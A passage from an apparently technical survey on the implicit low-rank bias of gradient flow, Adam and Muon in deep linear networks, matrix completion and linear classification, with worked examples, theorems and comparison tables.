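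so every weight in the middle layer can affect every observed entry. Shin and Yun call the dynamics decoupled if the observed entries split into groups such that the gradients $\nabla_\theta w_{ij}$ and $\nabla_\theta w_{pq}$ of entries from different groups are perpendicular throughout training. Otherwise the dynamics are coupled. In the diagonal 2 × 2 problem, the inner product of the two gradients is always zero at depth 2. At depth 3 it is the inner product of the two rows of $W_3$ times that of the two columns of $W_1$, which is generally nonzero. With three or more layers, continuously distributed random weights give coupled dynamics with probability 1, whatever the observation pattern.

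This bears on a question Menon (2024) posed about the same diagonal problem in *The geometry of the deep linear network*. In simulations, random starts led to rank-1 solutions that clustered near the all-ones matrix, which is the case $a=1$ above. Menon asked for a proof that the equation for balanced deep networks converges to a low-rank solution from suitable starts, and asked whether other starts lead to other solutions.

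Shin and Yun answered both parts for one family of starts, in which every layer has $\alpha$ on the diagonal and $\alpha/m$ elsewhere, with $m>1$. The layers are identical and symmetric, so they are balanced and follow Menon's equation. In the 2 × 2 problem, their singular vectors lie along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and by symmetry never turn. The two diagonal entries stay equal, so both singular values of $W$ feel the same pull $g=1-\tfrac12(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$, and the singular value equation becomes

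$$\dot\sigma_i=L\,\sigma_i^{2-2/L}\,g .$$

Training stops when $\sigma_1+\sigma_2=2$. At depth 2 the ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ never changes. For $m=3$, each layer has singular values $\tfrac43\alpha$ and $\tfrac23\alpha$, so the ratio is 4 and the final values are 1.6 and 0.4 at any scale. At depth 3 the conserved quantity is instead

$$\sigma_2^{-1/3}-\sigma_1^{-1/3}=\frac{3}{2\alpha}-\frac{3}{4\alpha}=\frac{0.75}{\alpha}.$$

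With $\sigma_1$ close to 2, this gives $\sigma_2\approx(0.75/\alpha+0.79)^{-3}$, which is 0.0018 for $\alpha=0.1$ and $2.3\cdot10^{-6}$ for $\alpha=0.01$. The table gives the final $\sigma_2$ for $m=3$ when networks of different depth start at the same end-to-end scale $\alpha^L$.

| Depth $L$ | $\alpha^L=10^{-3}$ | $\alpha^L=10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | $1.8\cdot10^{-3}$ | $2.3\cdot10^{-6}$ |
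| 4 | $3.4\cdot10^{-4}$ | $3.5\cdot10^{-7}$ |
| 5 | $1.6\cdot10^{-4}$ | $1.6\cdot10^{-7}$ |

For finite $m$ and depth 3 or more, the stable rank of the flow's limit tends to 1 as $\alpha\to0$. At any fixed $\alpha$ the flow's limit has rank 2, so the answer to Menon's first question is yes only in the limit $\alpha\to0$. The answer to the second is that if every layer starts at $\alpha I$, which corresponds to $m=\infty$, the flow ends at the identity matrix, whatever the depth.

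In this family, then, training tends to rank 1 exactly when the dynamics are coupled. Setting $m=\infty$ removes both the coupling and the head start of $\sigma_1$, but a head start alone is not enough to produce rank 1. If the layers start as diagonal matrices with unequal entries, such as $\mathrm{diag}(\alpha,\alpha/2)$, one singular value has a head start, but each fits its own target entry and the flow again ends at the identity. When the dynamics are coupled, the components along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ reduce the same error, so the one that grows first leaves almost none for the other to reduce.

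Coupled dynamics alone do not ensure a low-rank solution at a realistic initialization scale. With $m=100$, depth 3 and $\alpha=0.1$, the dynamics are coupled, but the final singular values are 1.29 and 0.71. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.01 gives 1.95 and 0.046. The closer the initial layers are to a multiple of the identity, the smaller the initialization must be to produce a low-rank solution.

The full theorem covers $d\times d$ matrices whose observed entries form $n$ square blocks of equal size along the diagonal and all equal the same positive number. Shin and Yun proved that the loss tends to zero and that at most $n$ singular values of the limit are nonzero. When the observed entries are the ten diagonal entries of a 10 × 10 matrix, all equal to 1, and $m=100$, a two-layer network ends with one singular value of 1.19 and nine of 0.98. With three layers and $\alpha=0.01$, the largest is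 9.99 and the other nine are 0.0011.

### Why pre-training can block recovery

Starting from weights that already fit some entries is very different from starting near zero. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found that pre-training on one matrix completion task can damage later performance on another. They compared this to critical periods in animals, when a temporary sensory deficit does permanent harm. Machine learning researchers usually call the effect loss of plasticity.

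Shin and Yun explain this for two-layer networks with the diagonal 2 × 2 problem. Pre-training from $\alpha I$ ends at $W_1=W_2=I$. Training then continues with the top right entry, which is 1, also observed. The pattern is now connected, and the only rank-1 completion has 1 in the bottom left. A two-layer network trained from scratch on these three entries approaches this completion as its initialisation shrinks to zero. The pre-trained network instead ends with about −0.03 in the bottom left and singular values of 1.61 and 0.64.

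This happens because the large weights let the network fit the new entry quickly, with a loss of at most $\tfrac12e^{-2t}$ after further training time $t$, so it settles at a nearby solution before its second singular value can shrink much. This is lazy training, in which the weights barely move while the loss falls to zero. Shin and Yun proved that the hidden entry stays negative after the start of the second phase for any positive new entry $w_{12}$. Their lower bound on the final stable rank is $1+e^{-8w_{12}/w}$, where $w$ is the value on the diagonal. The bound is informative only for small new entries. When $w_{12}=w$, it is 1.0003, while the actual stable rank is about 1.16.

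A second theorem covers larger matrices. If the weights are balanced and the loss is small enough when training resumes, the stable rank of each factor stays close to its value at that moment. In a 100 × 100 example where the true matrix has rank 1, the bound keeps each factor's stable rank above 94. The example is extreme, because the true entries in each row shrink by a factor of about 100 with each step to the right, which makes the bottom left entry around $10^{198}$ times the diagonal ones.

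In a more ordinary experiment, Shin and Yun trained on 2,000 entries of a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 and then added 1,000 more. Two-layer networks that continued from the first solution did worse than networks trained from scratch on all 3,000 entries. Deeper networks largely avoided the problem because they had already found lower-rank solutions. These results support lazy training from a high-rank solution as the explanation. They do not test the move from disconnected to connected data, because with about 20 observed entries per row, the graph was almost certainly connected from the start.

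Kleinman and colleagues had reported the opposite, with more damage in deeper networks. They trained for a fixed number of steps, whereas Shin and Yun trained until the loss fell below a threshold. Deep networks can take many steps to move away from small weights, so the difference in stopping rules may explain the disagreement.

### Starts without a proof

The table lists this section's theorems. They all concern gradient flow on the square loss, and their conclusions are all about the end-to-end matrix.

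| Result | Network and start | Observed entries | Conclusion | Zero loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, rank | depth 2, vanishing, full rank | any, if training reaches an optimum at each rank | lowest possible rank | assumed |
| Bai and colleagues, nuclear norm | depth 2, vanishing, full rank | disconnected, each piece complete | smallest nuclear norm | assumed |
| Shin and Yun, one column | depth 2, small $W_2$ | first column of a 2 × 2 matrix | close to rank 1 | assumed |
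| Shin and Yun, blocks | any depth, $\alpha$ and $\alpha/m$ in every layer | equal positive entries in diagonal blocks | stable rank tends to 1 as $\alpha\to0$ if $L\ge3$ and $m$ is finite | proved |
| Shin and Yun, pre-trained | depth 2, fits the diagonal from $\alpha I$ | diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix, then one more entry | stable rank bounded above 1 | proved |

The most important gap is for random initial weights. They give coupled dynamics at depth 3 or more, but no theorem shows that this coupling leads to low rank on disconnected data. The proof for the special family relies on symmetry to keep the singular vectors fixed, but with random initial weights they rotate during training. Unequal diagonal entries also break this symmetry.

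Experiments suggest that the result extends to both cases. Shin and Yun used 1,000 Gaussian initialisations on a 3 × 3 matrix with ones on the diagonal. The effective rank was clearly lower at depth 3 than at depth 2, and it fell further with more layers. They saw the same trend with noisy diagonal entries and with the diagonal 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.

*Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network* (2025) lists convergence to low-rank solutions in matrix completion as an open problem, and in August 2026 Chou and colleagues still reported only partial results on low-rank recovery by deep linear networks. Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, conjecture a general rule. They define an entropy that measures how many balanced weights produce the same end-to-end matrix, and subtract a small multiple of it from the loss. They propose that gradient descent finds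 the minimisers of this difference as the multiple tends to zero. Taken literally, the rule fails for the diagonal 2 × 2 problem. The entropy grows without limit as the two hidden entries do, while the loss stays at zero, so the difference has no minimum.

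## Random search, Adam and Muon compared with gradient descent

The results so far concern gradient flow, gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent. They leave open whether low rank comes from following the gradient or from the parameterisation. If most weights that fit the data produced low-rank matrices, almost any method of fitting the data would lead to a low-rank matrix. The volume hypothesis, a general version of this idea, is that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than the rest.

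### Guess and check

Guess and check tests the hypothesis without gradients. It draws random weights from a fixed distribution, the prior, until a draw has a training loss below a chosen threshold. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes conflicting experiments on neural networks. Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent, while Peleg and Hein found that it generalised worse, especially in wide networks.

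Alexander and colleagues studied matrix sensing, where they could prove results. They measured generalisation by the error in directions orthogonal to all the measurement matrices. The data give no direct information about these directions.

The first theorem, on width, covers networks of fixed depth with the identity, tanh or another odd activation, and priors with independent, symmetric entries scaled to the layer size. For a fixed threshold, as the width $k$ grows, the probability that a network generalises well given that it fits the data well approaches the probability that a network drawn at random, without using the data, generalises well. With a Gaussian prior, the two probabilities differ by order $1/\sqrt k$.

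With two linear layers, each entry of the product is a sum of $k$ independent terms, so the product approaches a matrix with independent Gaussian entries as $k$ grows. The components of such a matrix along the measurements are independent of its other components, so fitting the measurements does not change the distribution of the rest. Under restricted isometry, gradient descent from a small random start does recover the low-rank matrix in this setting, so the low rank in wide, shallow factorisations comes from gradient descent.

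A second theorem shows that depth, by contrast, helps guess and check generalise. At depth $d$, it fails to generalise with probability of order $1/d$. The theorem assumes linear layers, restricted isometry, a rank-1 target of Frobenius norm 1, and a Gaussian prior with the product of the layers rescaled to norm 1.

This happens because a product of many random matrices is close to rank 1. Each extra layer shrinks the ratio of the second singular value to the first by about 13% at width 5, but only 0.5% at width 100, according to the standard growth rates for products of square Gaussian matrices. Under restricted isometry, a nearly rank-1 matrix that fits the data must be close to the target.

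The experiments used 15 measurements of each target, a 5 × 5 matrix of rank 1 with 9 degrees of freedom, and eight runs per setting. In two-layer networks, guess and check got worse as width increased, until it did no better than a random draw. Gradient descent did well at every width with linear and tanh activations, and less well with leaky ReLU. At width 5, guess and check improved as depth increased to ten layers and approached the accuracy of gradient descent.

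Each explanation is therefore right for some architectures, but the theorems are not directly comparable. The depth theorem uses a prior normalised to the target's norm, while the width theorem does not. The width theorem also fixes the threshold before the width grows, so it does not rule out good generalisation with a much stricter threshold at each width. The width result is more relevant because ordinary networks are much wider than they are deep.

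### Steepest descent in other norms

If the descent matters, a different kind of descent may lead to a different rank. Steepest descent in a norm moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest among all directions of length 1 in that norm:

$$\arg\min_{\|D\|=1}\langle D,G\rangle ,$$

where $G$ is the gradient. With the Frobenius norm this is the normalised negative gradient. If the norm is the largest absolute entry, every entry moves by the same amount, in the direction $-\mathrm{sign}(G)$. With the spectral norm and $G=U\Sigma V^\top$, the direction is $-UV^\top$, which has the singular vectors of the gradient but makes all its nonzero singular values equal to 1. The matrix $UV^\top$ is the polar factor of $G$. For

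$$G=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},$$

the singular values are 4 and 2. The sign matrix has four ones and rank 1, while the polar factor is the identity, with rank 2.

Adam divides a running average of each gradient entry by the square root of a running average of that entry's square. When the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to ±1, so Adam resembles sign descent. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces a running average of the gradient matrix with an approximation of its polar factor. It normalises the average and applies five Newton–Schulz steps, which use a polynomial to bring the singular values near 1. A singular value that starts at 0.2% of the matrix's norm becomes about 0.86.

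Mirror flow changes the geometry in another way, by following $\frac{d}{dt}\nabla R(\theta)=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$ for a strictly convex function $R$. It reduces to gradient flow when $R=\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$.

### Margins in the optimiser's own norm

For smooth homogeneous networks of order $L$, Gronich and Vardi proved that the limit directions of Adam and Muon are KKT points of the max-margin problem with the Euclidean norm replaced by the largest absolute weight for Adam and the largest spectral norm of any layer for Muon. The theorem covers continuous-time versions with momentum and exact polar factors, and assumes that the weights converge to a direction with positive margin.

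The learning rate $\eta(t)$ must have an infinite integral and fall faster than $t^{1/L-1}$. For Adam it must also never increase. With two layers ($L=2$), $1/t$ meets these conditions, but $1/\sqrt t$ does not because it equals the bound. A constant learning rate does not fall fast enough at any depth.

This theorem covers Adam without the small stability constant that prevents division by zero. In an earlier analysis of a version of Adam that kept the constant, the relevant margin was Euclidean instead, because the constant eventually dominates the vanishing gradients. Steepest descent without momentum has the KKT property in any norm for ReLU networks too. The proof with momentum requires the activation patterns to stop changing, which apparently did not happen in Gronich and Vardi's ReLU experiments on MNIST.

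A different norm can remove the preference for low rank. In the earlier example of a two-layer linear network that represents a unit vector $\beta$, rank-one layers had a much smaller Euclidean norm than $W_1=I$ and $W_2=\beta^\top$. In Muon's norm both have size 1, so a large margin no longer favours rank one.

Without momentum, the layers of a linear network with one output can still approach rank one, because each layer's gradient is an outer product $ab^\top$, and so is its polar factor. If the weights converge in direction to a limit with positive margin, the direction of $a$ also converges, and the accumulated updates tend to a rank-one matrix. This argument fails with momentum, because an average of slightly different outer products has small extra singular values, and exact orthogonalisation raises them all to 1.

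*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) proves a similar margin theorem for mirror flow, in which the growth of $R$ at large weights determines the norm. The norm is the sum of absolute weights when $R$ is the hyperbolic entropy, and the $\ell_p$ norm when $R$ grows like the $p$-th power. In the paper's experiments, training with the hyperbolic entropy left fewer neurons active than gradient descent did. Having few active neurons limits a layer's rank, but the theorem gives no rank bound, and convergence to the limit direction can take exponentially long.

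### Muon in matrix factorisation

Gradient flow from a small start learns the components of a matrix one at a time. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, found that full-batch Muon does not do this when the target is fully observed. Once the singular vectors have aligned with the target, every singular value of each layer grows at the same speed. With two layers and a tiny start, a component with target $\mu$ is fully learned at time $\sqrt\mu$. For targets 2 and 1, the smaller component finishes at $t=1$ and the larger at $t\approx1.41$. The two singular values are equal until $t=1$, so the effective rank is 2, the maximum. Rhee and colleagues support this account with calculations and experiments rather than a full proof, and they use exact polar factors without momentum.

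Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, derived the growth law for any depth $L$, assuming balanced layers whose singular vectors match the target:

$$\dot\sigma=L\,\sigma^{1-1/L}\,\mathrm{sign}(\mu-\sigma).$$

The exponent is $2-2/L$ for gradient flow. Muon's exponent is below 1 at every depth, so a component grows to full size in bounded time no matter how small it starts.

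By the same law, Muon removes components whose target is zero. In a two-layer network where such a component starts at $10^{-4}$, Muon brings it to zero in about 1% of the time needed to learn a component with target 1. Gradient flow takes 45,000 units of time to shrink the zero-target component tenfold, about 10,000 times as long as it takes to learn half of the other component. When the whole matrix is observed and has low rank, Muon therefore reaches that rank quickly, although it passes through higher ranks on the way.

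Sign descent follows the same law if the singular vectors lie along the coordinate axes. In a simplified model, Adam does too, except when the gradient is below Adam's stability constant. Small components then grow slowly, as under gradient descent. With the usual constant of $10^{-8}$, two layers and a target of 1, this slowdown affects only singular values below about $10^{-16}$.

When the measurements are incomplete, parallel growth changes the solution as well as the path. An example is the earlier problem with one measurement, $x_1+2x_2=2$, when both layers start at $\alpha I$. Until the network fits the measurement, the negative gradient of each layer is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, whose polar factor is the identity. The layers therefore stay multiples of the identity, and training stops at $x_1=x_2=\tfrac23$ for every small $\alpha$. The gradient flow solution tends to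 $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ as $\alpha\to0$, which has lower rank and a smaller nuclear norm. The conclusion of the 2017 theorem for commuting measurements therefore does not hold for full-batch Muon.

Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, found a similar tendency when training a single matrix on incomplete data. They analysed a related flow along the set of exact fits and gave a measurement-dependent condition under which the nonzero singular values become more equal. In their matrix sensing experiments, Muon's solutions differed from those with the smallest nuclear norm.

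It is also unclear whether Muon has a practical advantage on these problems. *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* (Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger, 2026) compares carefully tuned Muon with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and finds that Muon does not consistently do better on low-rank factorisation.

### Small batches bring back an order

Gradient noise barely changes the order of learning under SGD in linear networks, but it matters more for Muon. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) explains this by averaging the sign function over the noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the average sign of a noisy gradient is 0.08 when the true gradient is 0.1 and 0.16 when it is 0.2. The average update is therefore roughly proportional to the gradient, although each update discards the gradient's size.

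For fully observed targets and aligned singular vectors, the averaged dynamics are, up to a change of time scale,

$$\dot\sigma=\sigma^{1-1/L}(\mu-\sigma),$$

so larger components now grow faster. The separation is still much weaker than under gradient flow. With two layers, a vanishing start and targets 2 and 1, the smaller component has already reached 0.31 when the larger one is halfway. Under gradient flow from $10^{-6}$, it was at 0.0014. A smaller start cannot widen the gap, because the exponent is below 1. Jacobs and Burkholz saw longer delays in real small-batch training than in this model. They suggest that the model misses them because its noise is equally strong in all directions, whereas mini-batch noise has low rank.

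For diagonal linear networks with the square loss, they also found that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, the averaged dynamics converge to the exact fit with the smallest $\sum_i|\theta_i|^{1+1/L}$. Minimising this sum favours sparse solutions weakly at depth 2 and strongly at large depth. The table applies the result to the measurement $x_1+2x_2=2$.

| Training | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
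| Gradient descent on the matrix itself, from zero | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Gradient flow, two layers, vanishing start | 0 | 1 |
| Full-batch Muon, two layers | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Muon with averaged noise, two layers | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Muon with averaged noise, 20 layers | $10^{-6}$ | 1.00 |

An experiment with a 20-layer diagonal network agreed with this prediction. The true solution had five nonzero coefficients. Full-batch sign descent found a dense solution that fitted the data but had a large error. With small batches or added noise, it found the sparse solution.

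The evidence from transformers is mixed. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet with Muon, and the effective rank of the product of its query and key matrices rose by about 42% from the smallest batch size to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when the learning rate increased with the batch size. The language models were all trained on the same number of tokens, so those with larger batches took fewer steps, which could itself affect the rank.

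### Exact and practical Muon in linear classification

The simplest classification problem for Muon has one weight matrix $W$ and scores each input matrix $X$ by $\langle X,W\rangle$. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis proved in 2025 that Muon with exact polar factors maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm of $W$. Maximising this margin does not favour low rank. For a single example $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ with label $+1$, the smallest $W$ with margin 1 is the rank-2 matrix $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ in the spectral norm, the rank-2 matrix $\mathrm{diag}(0.4,0.2)$ in the Frobenius norm and the rank-1 matrix $\mathrm{diag}(0.5,0)$ in the nuclear norm.

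The rank of the spectral solution can depend on the data. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) studies inputs that combine a shared low-rank signal with a rank-one pattern specific to each example, which the classifier can use to memorise wrong labels. If these patterns point in unrelated directions, the memorising part of the limit has rank $n$ for $n$ examples, with equal nonzero singular values. If the patterns share one singular direction, the memorising part has rank one. In a simulation with 100 examples and labels flipped with probability 45%, exact spectral descent generalised much better than gradient descent when the patterns shared a direction, and much worse when they were unrelated.

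Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (October 2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that practical Muon converges to the same Frobenius max-margin direction as gradient descent. Their theorem assumes linearly separable data, full batches, a fixed number of Newton–Schulz steps and a sufficiently small constant step size. It covers the exponential loss without momentum and the logistic loss with or without momentum.

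The reason is a small constant $\varepsilon$, usually $10^{-7}$, in the normalisation $G/(\|G\|_F+\varepsilon)$. As the loss tends to zero, the gradient becomes much smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the normalised matrix also tends to zero. Near zero the polynomial is almost linear, with slope 3.4445, and five steps multiply its input by about 485. The update is then

$$-\eta\,\frac{485}{\varepsilon}\,G+O(\|G\|_F^2),$$

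which is a gradient descent step plus a small error. The errors have a finite sum, so Muon stays within a bounded distance of a gradient descent path. Since the weights grow without limit, the two have the same limit direction.

Both ingredients are necessary. With $\varepsilon=0$ and five Newton–Schulz steps, the example $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ gives a limiting $W$ whose diagonal entries have a ratio of about 0.62. The ratio is 2 for the Frobenius solution and 1 for the spectral solution, so the limit is neither of these. To recover the spectral margin with a fixed $\varepsilon$, Wu and colleagues used a different, cubic polynomial and let the number of steps grow with the logarithm of training time. By the millionth update, their schedule requires 69 Newton–Schulz steps.

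With the default settings, the change to gradient descent happens only once the gradient norm is well below $2\cdot10^{-10}$, which is far smaller than the gradients in language-model training. For inputs of norm at most 1 and the logistic loss, the theorem also requires a step size below about $8\cdot10^{-10}$. That condition is probably stricter than necessary, because experiments on the same example with a step size of 0.05 also approached the Frobenius direction.

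### Which low-rank results carry over

Most proofs of low rank rely on gradient flow's conservation law between layers. Muon conserves a different quantity, $\sqrt{P^\top P}-\sqrt{Q^\top Q}$ for a product $PQ^\top$, and only after the singular vectors have aligned, so those proofs do not apply to Muon. The table compares the main results.

| Result | Gradient descent or flow | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
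| Limit direction is a KKT point of a margin problem | proved for homogeneous networks, including ReLU under gradient flow | proved for smooth networks in the largest-entry norm, if the direction converges | proved for smooth networks in the spectral norm, if the direction converges |
| Rank-one layers in linear classifiers with one output | proved | not proved | holds for exact polar factors without momentum, if the direction converges to a positive margin |
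| Low-rank recovery under restricted isometry | proved | not proved | not proved |
| Components learned one at a time | proved in several linear models | parallel in a simplified model | parallel in full-batch models, partly ordered with noise |
| First layer of rank at most 2 on nearly orthogonal data | proved for leaky ReLU under gradient flow | not proved | not proved |

The sudden fall in stable rank that Frei and colleagues proved for two-layer networks may not carry over to Muon, because it depends on a first gradient that is close to rank one. Exact orthogonalisation would give the gradient's small remaining directions the same weight as the main one, and five Newton–Schulz steps can enlarge them by a factor of up to 485. By contrast, the rank bound for SGD with weight decay depends only on the rank of each update, so it extends to Muon without momentum.
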